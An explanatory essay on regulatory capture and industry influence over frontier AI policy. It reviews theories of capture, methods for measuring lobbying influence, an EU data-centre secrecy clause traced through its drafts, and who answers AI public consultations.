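# Do developers and their networks have too much weight in frontier AI policy?

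## What would it mean to give developers too much weight?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few companies train these models, and the best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. "Developer" here means a company that trains them, not one of the many firms that only use or resell them. A developer's network consists of its trade associations and investors, the research and advocacy groups it helps fund, and former employees who now work in government or at policy institutes.

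Policy for these models is made in roughly three ways. Sometimes companies make voluntary commitments. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which President Trump signed with executives of the five companies above and of the chipmaker Nvidia. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is a single page of promises that carries no penalties and names no supervising agency. Sometimes companies and public authorities work on one text together, as they did on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where model providers commented as the code went through several drafts.

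Sometimes the state drafts rules after consulting others. In the United States, agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before they issue the final rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure in detail. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating body that Trump announced in October 2026, is a looser current case. It is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations and report within 120 days, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

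"Industry-led policy-making" fits voluntary commitments best, but a consultation can be industry-led too, if companies supply most of the advice.

### Why governments ask developers at all

Developers have influence over frontier AI policy mostly because they know things that nobody else does. They watch a model's behaviour during training, long before outsiders have access to it, and they later see what millions of users do with it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds two gaps on the government's side. Agencies lack specialists (he cites a federal audit office on "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise"), partly because they cannot match private pay. Even a well-staffed agency would not know how companies tune their systems in deployment or how they trade one goal against another, since engineers never write down much of that knowledge. Higher salaries would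 help agencies hire specialists but would do much less to give them this unwritten knowledge.

Developers can also say whether a rule would work. A test that looks sensible to a lawyer may be impossible to run or trivial to pass, and the engineers who would run it can point that out before the rule takes effect. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, says consultations provide this kind of practical insight. National Law Review's article adds that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly go out of date.

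Consultation may also make companies more willing to comply. Von Knebel argues that broad consultation creates buy-in, and a company that helped shape a rule presumably has less reason to fight it in court. Buy-in matters even more under a voluntary scheme, because a text that the companies refuse to sign has no effect.

These are good reasons, but they justify less than people sometimes claim. Developers' private knowledge is a reason to question them and insist on answers, but a much weaker reason to let them draft the rule. The compliance argument depends on how much power the state has. A legislature that can impose large fines still needs a workable rule, but it doesn't need the companies to be enthusiastic about it.

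The knowledge also comes from an interested party. Dickinson describes firms that present their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to match them. Von Knebel warns of information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by flooding officials with complex material or sharing information selectively. An agency that cannot check what it receives is vulnerable to both.

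### Participation, access, influence and capture

People often treat evidence that developers were present in policy discussions as proof that they got their way. An invented case helps to distinguish the steps between the two. Suppose a government plans to give developers 24 hours to report serious incidents, such as a model breaking into an outside computer system during a test. A developer called Marlow would prefer 72 hours.

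Marlow and forty other organisations each send in a comment asking for 72 hours. This is *participation*, which means being present in the process through a comment or a seat.

The officials writing the rule then hold three private meetings with Marlow's head of policy. A consumer group that also sent a comment gets none. Marlow now has *access*, meaning more direct contact with the officials than other participants get.

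The final rule gives 72 hours. Marlow had *influence* only if the rule would have kept the 24-hour deadline without it. Marlow could have got what it asked for without affecting the outcome. The national cybersecurity agency may also have asked for 72 hours, arguing that first-day reports are mostly guesswork, or officials may have put 24 hours in the draft expecting to give it up.

Over the next six years the agency lengthens the deadline again, exempts the kind of model that Marlow sells most, and stops publishing the reports. Marlow presses for each change, and each one leaves the public less protected. The word *capture* fits only at this point, because it means lasting influence by a regulated industry that shifts regulation from serving the public interest to serving the industry's.

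None of these steps proves the next. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court. So even if the agency had discussed Marlow's letter at length in its official notice, that alone would be poor evidence of influence. Influence can also be benign. If reports filed after three days are more useful than reports filed after one, Marlow's influence improved the rule.

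### What scholars mean by capture

The modern theory starts with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This is a claim about where most regulation comes from, but people routinely cite it as the definition of regulatory capture. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in his article.

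Stigler argued that an industry can profit in several ways from the state's power to coerce, which no private party shares. A cash subsidy is the most obvious way, but it attracts new firms that then share it, so an industry with enough political power will prefer rules that keep newcomers out. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because studying and voting on every issue would take far too much time and effort, so they leave the details to representatives with wide discretion. The industry follows those details closely because it has a great deal at stake in one narrow question. Dickinson applies this reasoning to AI, where an expensive safety standard could keep new firms out, as the airline board did.

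In a 2006 review that Dickinson quotes, Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture in a broad sense and a narrow one. Broadly, it is the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". Narrowly, it is what happens when regulated monopolies "end up manipulating the state agencies" meant to control them. Neither definition fits frontier AI well. Under the broad one, Marlow's single win on the deadline would count as capture, and so would a win by a trade union or a charity. The narrow one applies only to a monopoly with an agency in charge of it, but several developers compete in frontier AI, and the White House accord, for example, puts no agency in charge of them.

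Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it directs that regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's. They warn that a rule can suit an industry without being captured. This may happen by coincidence, by mistake, because an agency slowly drifted, or because a rule that serves the public happens to serve the industry too.

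An 1892 letter that scholars often quote as proof of regulatory capture shows only what one interested observer expected a regulator to do. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. A leaked memo in which a developer boasted of a friendly regulator would be weak evidence of capture for the same reason.

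Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, or calls for replacing the policy and the agency entirely. Capture is often used to argue for deregulation, and Dickinson uses it to argue against new AI statutes, but weak capture only justifies repairing the rules, not doing without them.

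The main complaint about this definition is that almost no case can meet it. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that the book's editors doubt whether any case meets it without controversy. Even the benefit to industry can be hard to establish. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* imagines an industry whose lobbying cuts the cost of a new standard from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The lobbying saves the industry money, but the industry is still worse off than it would be without the standard.

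Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture this way. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, given how loosely people otherwise use the word. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a rule captured when they had not gotten what they wanted from it.

### Four standards for a fair share

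Developers could have too much weight without having captured anything. But that judgment requires a view of how much weight would be right, and there are at least four serious ones.

One possible standard is **equal voice per person**. A rule binds everyone, whether or not they asked for it, a point Stigler made about transport subsidies, which non-travellers must also pay for. It is therefore hard to see why a chief executive should have more say than a bus driver. But this principle was built for elections and fits the drafting of technical rules badly. Most people have no opinion on whether an incident report is due in 24 hours or 72. Weighting everyone equally would also give a copied form letter as much influence as forty pages of analysis, and would let a mildly interested majority overrule a few people whose livelihoods depend on the answer.

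**Voice in proportion to how much one is affected.** This standard answers the last worry. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended a version of it in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), and it appeals because people who must live with a decision should have the most say in it. It would give developers a large say, since a single rule can cost them a fortune, but other groups have stakes too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools and universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose economic interests AI may threaten, and treats their pressure on a central regulator as a danger alongside capture by the AI industry. On Stigler's account, however, a large, concentrated stake is what gives an industry its political advantage, so the standard risks justifying the influence it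 is supposed to limit. Someone must also decide how to weigh a developer's lost profit against a small risk of disaster spread over everybody.

One standard is that influence over policy should be proportional to relevant knowledge. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. Few people would support that in elections today, but governments do something similar when they appoint expert panels, because an ill-informed rule can hurt everyone under it. The knowledge has to be relevant to the question being decided. A developer may know better than anyone how often its model misbehaves, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear in exchange for cheaper software. This standard justifies giving developers more weight only if they share their evidence with policymakers, and researchers can test whether they do.

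**Whatever weight yields the rule that best serves the public.** On this view the distribution of voice has no value of its own, and what matters is whether people end up safer and better off. It can favour a surprising amount of industry influence. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* develops a formal model in which some lobbying merely bends the policy-maker's preferences while other lobbying also produces useful information. Because the chance to bend the outcome gives the industry a reason to produce that information, making the policy-maker wholly immune to capture is not generally the best arrangement. (The model establishes that the trade-off can exist; it gives no estimate of its size in AI.)

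The standard is hard to apply because one must first know which rule is best, and the parties usually disagree about that. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways to measure the public interest, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but decline to choose between them. A rule that one company dictated would also meet the standard if it turned out well, though many people would object to it whatever the result.

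The four can lead to opposite conclusions about the same body. Von Knebel describes the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines and had four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

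The group fails on equal voice, as any appointed panel of 52 would. It also does badly on stakes, if one thinks that people under surveillance had the most to lose from dropping that red line. How well it does on knowledge depends on the subject, because a panel full of industry engineers is well equipped to discuss how systems work, but four ethicists are few for a document about ethics. The group's best defence is its results, since the guidelines won praise around the world as state of the art, although critics called them "ethics washing" meant to delay real regulation. More seats for civil society would have helped on equal voice and stakes almost by definition. Whether they would have produced better guidelines depends on what the new members argued for and whether the others gave way, which a membership list doesn't show.

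## How can influence on a rule be measured?

Marlow influenced the incident-reporting deadline only if the government would have set a different one without it. Nobody can observe what the government would otherwise have written, so every measure of influence rests on a guess about it. Some guesses are much better than others. Asking experts for their opinion is the weakest of the methods below, and tracing a clause through dated drafts is the strongest, although people can still disagree about what even a good set of drafts shows.

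### Asking experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They asked the experts which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were influencing the process, and how. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

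Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, which roughly means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, and ten named academic capture, where industry shapes research, for instance by funding it. Nine named information management, or control over what officials learn. Seven named cultural capture through status, where officials defer to people whose standing impresses them, and seven named media capture.

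These numbers are counts of opinions, so 15 mentions of agenda-setting don't show that it changed more rules than media capture did, or that it changed any. The count gives equal weight to an expert who sat in the meetings and one who read about them in a newspaper. Experts in a small field also talk to each other, so their 15 answers provide less evidence than 15 independent observations would. With a group this small, the results depend a lot on who is in it, because company lobbyists, former agency staff and campaigners would each have seen different parts of the process. The interviews also predate October 2024, so they describe an earlier period of US policy.

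One advantage of interviews is that they can cover events that left no text. If a company persuades an official not to propose a rule, there is no draft to compare, and someone who was there may be the only source.

Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), a broader exercise in expert judgment, gave quite different results. It reports how often policy historians credited interest groups with significant changes in US policy. The historians often credited advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although businesses and trade associations are much more numerous. The influence they reported had also not grown since the 1960s, despite a large increase in lobbying. Historians have the benefit of hindsight, but they mostly write about big changes that happened. A company that gets a definition narrowed, or keeps a proposal off the agenda, is unlikely to appear in their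 books. So business could look weaker in the historians' accounts than in the experts' without either group being wrong.

### Counting cases in the news

News reports at least give researchers a record that others can check. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from existing literature and media reports. They applied it to 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the closing negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances that fitted a pattern, or about two and a half per article.

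The most common instances fell under "narrative capture", which includes claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contested readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Neither is evidence that a company changed a rule. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes narrative capture as *attempts* to influence officials or regulations. An official can hear that regulation stifles innovation and regulate anyway, and a company that breaks a copyright law does not change it. The university's article also quotes the research as saying that it "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

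The choice of events probably affects the result too. Executives and ministers give speeches at summits, and journalists report on them, so a sample from those weeks is likely to contain a lot of rhetoric about innovation and much less about, say, a trade association's comments on the annex to a technical regulation. A sample of ordinary weeks might have yielded fewer instances or a different mix.

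The 249 instances also have no comparison group. They all concern industry, so they can't show whether companies tried harder or succeeded more often than unions or safety groups. Some of the coding must depend on the coder's politics. Birhane and colleagues mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025. They treat this as political leaders setting the stage to undermine existing rules, but her supporters would probably call it a policy choice.

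The list of 27 patterns seems more useful than the count, because researchers can use it to decide where to look for influence. They then need a method for examining the rules themselves.

### Comparing requests with results

The usual method is preference attainment, which compares what each participant asked for with what the final text contains. Suppose Marlow's government drafts a law on safety testing, and researchers place every position on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100. The draft scores 80. Marlow wants 30, civil society groups want 90, and the final law scores 60.

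The final law is 30 points from what each side wanted, so the two sides look equally influential if only the final law is considered. But the draft was 50 points from Marlow's position and only 10 from civil society's, so the text moved 20 points towards Marlow and away from civil society. A researcher who leaves out the draft will miss this shift and report a fair compromise.

It is tempting to call those 20 points Marlow's influence. But suppose the finance minister read a cost estimate over the summer, decided that the tests were too expensive, and never opened Marlow's letter. The draft would still stand at 80 and the final law at 60. All three stories in this table produce the same observed numbers:

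| What happened | The law without Marlow | Marlow's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow persuaded a government that would otherwise have kept its draft | 80 | 20 points |
| The finance ministry wanted a cheaper law, and Marlow added to the pressure | 70 | 10 points |
| The government changed its own mind | 60 | None |

Measuring influence requires the numbers in the middle column, which preference attainment doesn't provide. It can even miss influence on the losing side. If the government would have gone down to 50 without civil society's objections, those groups raised the final law by 10 points, even though they finished further from their goal than they began.

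The method also assumes that groups ask for what they actually want. Marlow may ask for 30 because it hopes to settle at 60, in which case it got everything it wanted but is scored as only partly successful. A group that asks for whatever the government already plans to do will get a perfect score without affecting anything. And a single scale doesn't show which provisions changed. Dropping the fines and dropping the outside audits might each move the law down 20 points, but the resulting laws would be very different.

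Studying many rules helps with some of this. One government may change its mind by coincidence just after a company writes to it. If rules keep moving towards business after business comments, and seldom move towards anyone else, coincidence becomes a poor explanation. (A government that leaned towards business all along would still produce the same pattern.)

### The record in US rulemaking

US federal agencies have published enough rules and comments for researchers to try to measure commenters' influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had important influence over the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

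According to Tran and colleagues, earlier studies found little evidence that taking part in rulemaking gave industry disproportionate influence, while later work with access to more data found a business advantage. The additional data is some reason to prefer the later result. But Tran and colleagues also report that when researchers use computers to compare large numbers of comments with the finished rules, the link between requests and outcomes is weak at best. It is therefore reasonable to expect a business advantage by default, but the question is not settled.

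Attention from Congress also seems to limit interest groups' influence on rules. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found this effect in a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 interest-group comments. Most federal rules are obscure. If frontier AI gets more attention from Congress than the average rule, evidence from federal rules in general may overstate what a developer can achieve by commenting.

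Any advantage businesses have in rulemaking may come from the content of their comments rather than from agencies favouring businesses as such. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A company with engineers and lawyers can supply those more easily than a tenants' association can. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, whose research the Niskanen Center describes, found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of organisationally diverse groups. A developer may therefore have more influence when it signs a letter with a hospital association and a university than when it comments alone, but simply comparing business and non-business commenters would not show that the coalition made the difference.

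The comments that an agency cites are an unreliable measure of influence. In Love's study of 854 rules, roughly two-thirds of citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, the comments that agencies cited and then rejected came particularly from well-resourced groups, so a researcher who treated every citation as a win would miscount many of those groups' defeats. The remaining third aren't all wins either, since an agency can cite a comment that agrees with a change it had already decided to make.

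Love's result is compatible with Yackee and Yackee's. Most cited comments can fail while the ones that succeed still come disproportionately from business.

### Matching the wording

Text reuse, where the same sentence appears in a lobbyist's letter and in a law, is much more specific evidence than a position on a scale. A recent European case is about as clear as such cases get. It concerns data centres, not AI models, but involves some of the same companies. The two organisations are Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

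In 2023 the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to require operators of larger data centres to publish information about their energy and water use, except for trade secrets. The European Commission then wrote a regulation detailing how operators should report to a European database. In April 2026 two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and AlgorithmWatch, accused the Commission of copying a secrecy clause from industry into that regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares the texts side by side and says that Microsoft and DigitalEurope had submitted identical amendments. The journalists Schmidt and Joyner (2026) published the findings in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, with partners including the *Guardian* and *Le Monde*.

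The documents support most of the accusation. In its submission of January 15, 2024, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) proposed that the Commission and member states keep confidential everything that data centre operators reported. It asked them to treat the data as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres", under two exceptions in the EU's laws on access to documents and to environmental information. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) contains the same phrase and cites the same two exceptions in the same order. Nearly all of the preamble passage justifying the secrecy also matches the association's proposal.

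The Commission did edit the text. It specified that the secrecy applied to "individual data centres", left out a reference to calculated sustainability indicators, and corrected DigitalEurope's error in the number of the directive.

Two drafters would not arrive at this wording independently. But matching text can mislead, because DigitalEurope's submission reprints the Commission's draft article next to the proposed changes. Software that compared only the submission with the final regulation would find several matching paragraphs that the Commission had written itself. Shared wording shows that two documents are related, but an earlier draft is needed to show who copied from whom.

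The method also misses a lot of influence, because an official whom a lobbyist persuades in conversation can write the exemption in her own words, and no software will detect it. In other cases, an official borrows a lobbyist's wording for a policy she has already settled on, so the lobbyist has little or no effect on what the rule does.

### Following a change through the drafts

The data-centre case is stronger evidence than a simple match because the earlier draft is available. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation*, dated December 11, 2023, provided for publishing the data "in an aggregated manner", as totals for each member state and for the EU. It gave national governments and the Commission access to the full data and had no provision for keeping it confidential. DigitalEurope sent its amendment five weeks later. The Commission adopted the final regulation,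 with the confidentiality clause, on March 14, 2024.

The Commission disputes what this sequence means. An unnamed official told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal, that many comments had addressed the topic, and that the Commission had, as usual, adopted a text reflecting the feedback. After publication, a spokeswoman said, "We reject the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying," according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

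The spokeswoman is right in a literal sense, since the Commission changed some words. The official's argument deserves more attention, because the December draft already kept figures for single facilities out of the public database, so the Commission did not go from full openness to secrecy. But leaving a figure unpublished is different from classifying it. Under the draft, a journalist or local resident could still have requested the figures under the EU's access laws. DigitalEurope gave this as its reason for wanting the change, warning in its submission of "potential reactive data publication in response to access requests from competitors and NGOs". The clause was evidently meant to prevent such disclosure.

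These documents strongly suggest that industry influenced the clause, which appeared only after the submission, used its wording and addressed the problem it raised. But the Commission might have written something similar anyway. Other commenters, or a national government, may have asked for the same protection. Sources close to the Commission also told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if their individual figures became public, a concern it could have reached on its own. Even with those figures kept secret, only 36 per cent of eligible data centres had reported when the investigation appeared. Internal notes from the two months between the submission and the final text would probably show whether the Commission would have added a similar clause without the submission.

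DigitalEurope also lost several of its requests, a fact missing from the headlines. It wanted the Commission to erase the reported data within two years, but the final regulation does not require this. It wanted to remove the floor area of computer rooms from the reporting list, but the Commission kept it. It asked for leniency in the first year and got some, since operators could omit certain indicators they couldn't collect for technical reasons. Its objection to reporting data traffic failed in 2024, but in September 2026 the Commission proposed dropping the traffic indicators, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). A study that looked only at the 2024 text would have counted the traffic objection as a defeat.

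The case is weak evidence of how often such copying happens. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Schmidt and Joyner that he had never seen such a striking example, and watchdogs publicise the most striking ones. To estimate a rate, someone would have to check a representative sample of rules, including those where lobbyists submitted amendments without success.

Whether the influence did harm is a separate question. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, thought officials should decide case by case which figures deserve protection. *MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting Microsoft lobbying into data centre law* (Pacheco, 2026) describes a letter in which 35 Green and Socialist members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause.

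The Commission has since proposed partial disclosure. Under its September 2026 proposal, each data centre would get a public label from August 2027, with A to G grades for energy and water efficiency, but other facility-level information would stay confidential. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess* reports that a Spanish member of the European Parliament asked in committee on November 10 for each facility's consumption figures. But Parliament can only accept or reject the proposal, not amend it.

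Drafts can also be compared across larger numbers of rules. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews agency rules before they take effect. Haeder and Yackee compared changes in the rules' text with records of the office's meetings with outside groups. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, more lobbying was associated with more extensive changes, and the process tended to favour business lobbyists, who typically wanted weaker protections. The Center is an advocacy group that tracks these meetings itself and sees the office as deregulatory. The correlation could also arise because controversial or badly drafted rules attract more lobbyists and need more changes regardless of the lobbying.

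Comparing drafts also misses any influence on the first draft, and work on a rule usually starts before that draft is written. Before the December 2023 draft of the data-centre rules, the Commission had held three workshops, with an average of more than 150 participants each, and received over a hundred papers and comments. DigitalEurope says it repeatedly raised commercial sensitivity during that period. It also cites a June 2023 draft technical report for the Commission, which accepted that some data about individual facilities should stay private. Industry may therefore have helped shape the December draft too, in which case a comparison that starts there understates its influence.

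## Who answers public consultations on AI, and what evidence do they bring?

Written consultations are among the easiest parts of policy-making to study, because many governments publish the comments they receive. In the United States, an agency opens one by posting a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with some background, a list of questions and a deadline. An agency that has proposed a rule must respond to every material comment, roughly any that could change the rule, but one that has only issued a request for information, which invites comments before it writes a policy, does not have to respond.

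Researchers usually sort the comments by who sent them, and the result depends on what they count. Tran and colleagues reproduce two comments, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies. The text was otherwise nearly identical and attacked OpenAI and Google for seeking exemptions from copyright law. These comments would count as two submissions from people with incomes at risk, but as one argument.

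Trade associations cause the opposite problem. A single comment from DigitalEurope represents all its members, each of which can also send its own. Some organisations also comment repeatedly, so counting submissions gives them more weight than counting organisations would. Counting pages gives the most weight to whoever can afford to hire writers, although it is probably the best guide to how much officials had to read.

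### Three consultations

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in three countries that publish the comments they receive, a condition that excluded Canada. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked about the risks and benefits of open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and publishing them lets anyone run and modify the model. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably.

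| | United States (2024) | Australia (2023) | Colombia (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 326 | 510, of which 447 published | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Firms | 9% | 24% | 25% (whole private sector) |
| Trade associations | 3% | 7% | Not listed separately |
| Universities and research groups | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| Government bodies | 0% | 1% | 11% |
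| Other | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Companies were a minority of respondents in all three consultations, and only a few of them can have been frontier developers. In the United States, individuals outnumbered companies eight to one.

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found that most of the individuals who answered the US call had a direct stake in it, for example as engineers, artists or teachers. Very few wrote as ordinary consumers, so the respondents were not a cross-section of the public. A third of the individuals, 81 of 241, chose to be anonymous. Some of them gave only a profession, such as "employee of an AI company", so a few may have been developers' own staff.

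The individuals who commented also seem to have differed from the public in their opinions. Most of them supported open systems, but in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, only 23 per cent supported making powerful AI models open source and 47 per cent were opposed. Although the poll question was narrower than NTIA's, the gap is so large that it is hard to treat the comments as public opinion.

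The columns of the table aren't fully comparable either. Colombia's online form asked people for their sector, so a professor answering for herself would count as academia there but might count as an individual in the United States. In Australia, 63 of the 510 submissions stayed confidential. Firms sent 24 per cent of the published ones, but their share of the total could be anywhere from 21 to 33 per cent, depending on how many of the confidential ones they sent.

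None of the three governments did much to attract newcomers, according to Aaronson and Moreno. NTIA's head promoted the US call in speeches at Washington think tanks, including one six days before the deadline. The notice contained 52 questions, and most respondents answered only one or two. Databricks, a company that sells data processing and hosting, was one of the few to answer them all. A list that long favours organisations with policy staff.

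Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its draft roadmap. The ministry did not attach the draft to its announcements, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia did better, with a two-month comment period, a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables. It may also have benefited from unusual public interest, because the consultation overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used algorithms to reclaim welfare payments.

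Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. NTIA's final report barely referred to the comments, by Aaronson's account, and the agency turned down her request to discuss them. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but Aaronson and Moreno found the draft's structure and content unchanged. Australia took five months, then published a report that set out people's concerns and the government's planned responses, including a temporary expert group on guardrails for AI. The government took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual, among others.

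Participation is also thin beyond these three cases. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined 68 countries and the European Union, 43 of which had a national AI strategy by October 2022. Only 18 had tried to involve citizens in developing it, 13 had invited anyone to comment, and four showed how the comments had shaped the text. Most of the people who commented already knew about AI. An organised group can easily stand out when so few people write in, but companies were far from the only organised groups to do so.

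### What the comments cite

To study the evidence in public comments, Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 US dockets, which are the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 dockets concerned AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

They then excluded every comment shorter than two pages, reasoning that such comments rarely contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. They also removed supplementary attachments, copies of campaign letters and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group.

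This filtering makes sense for a study of citations, since a half-page note seldom has any. But the remaining comments don't represent everyone who took part. Businesses sent 27 per cent of them, but their share would have been about 6 per cent if the short comments from individuals had been kept. People could therefore use the same study to argue either that industry dominates US consultations on AI or that it hardly features in them.

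A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities had 2.4 times as many, those from civil society groups 2.3 times, those from government bodies 2.2 times and those from trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals' comments had fewer citations than those from businesses.

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that includes technical reports, news articles and company blogs. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited research about as often as businesses but cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally about their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so,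 anyone who reads only a company's own comment will underestimate the case that industry makes on its behalf.

A language model extracted these citations from the comments, and fixed rules, such as matching web addresses, sorted most of them by type. When the researchers checked the extraction against comments they had coded by hand, the software had found between 81 and 90 per cent of the references, and roughly a fifth of what it returned was wrong. Errors of that size are unlikely to produce a twofold difference between groups, unless the software did much worse on one group's comments than on another's. (The results table for one of the main statistical models also lists 26 dockets instead of 40, without an explanation.)

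About half of business comments referred to something the company had produced, and the researchers found no reliable difference from other groups. Self-citation was concentrated, with 38 commenters making 55 per cent of it. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten were companies, nine were universities and six were trade associations. The paper says at one point in its discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but this doesn't match its figures. Universities had written 40 per cent of the research articles they cited, while businesses had written 16 per cent of theirs.

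Businesses did stand out when they cited their own research, 64 per cent of which consisted of preprints (papers posted before peer review). The figure was 49 per cent for civil society groups and 39 per cent for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research, and they made up 42 per cent of all the research articles cited, with no significant difference between groups overall. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, so a handful of companies could account for it. Still, officials have good reason to seek an independent opinion on a company's unreviewed research about its own product.

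Tran and colleagues go further than their data when they interpret these results. They borrow two terms from the policy scholar Roger Pielke, describing civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to policy-makers, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. But a campaign group can cite sixty sources that all support one policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations, so it is hard to tell which groups widened the choices.

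### Do companies flood regulators with information?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner gave the fullest account of how industry could gain influence by submitting too much information, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She argues that US law sets no limit on what people can submit to an agency, but the agency has to consider all of it. A court may later ask why it ignored a technical objection, so a company that might sue has every reason to raise as many as possible. Officials spend their time on these objections. Groups with less money can't keep up with the growing record and start to drop out, so officials end up hearing mostly from one side.

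Wagner argues that information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry, or when companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. She developed the idea mainly from the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) long and very technical rules on pollution and toxics.

Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that comments *alone* are a means of information capture in AI consultations. If they were, one would expect businesses to supply most of the technical material and other groups to gradually drop out, but the researchers found neither pattern in the citations.

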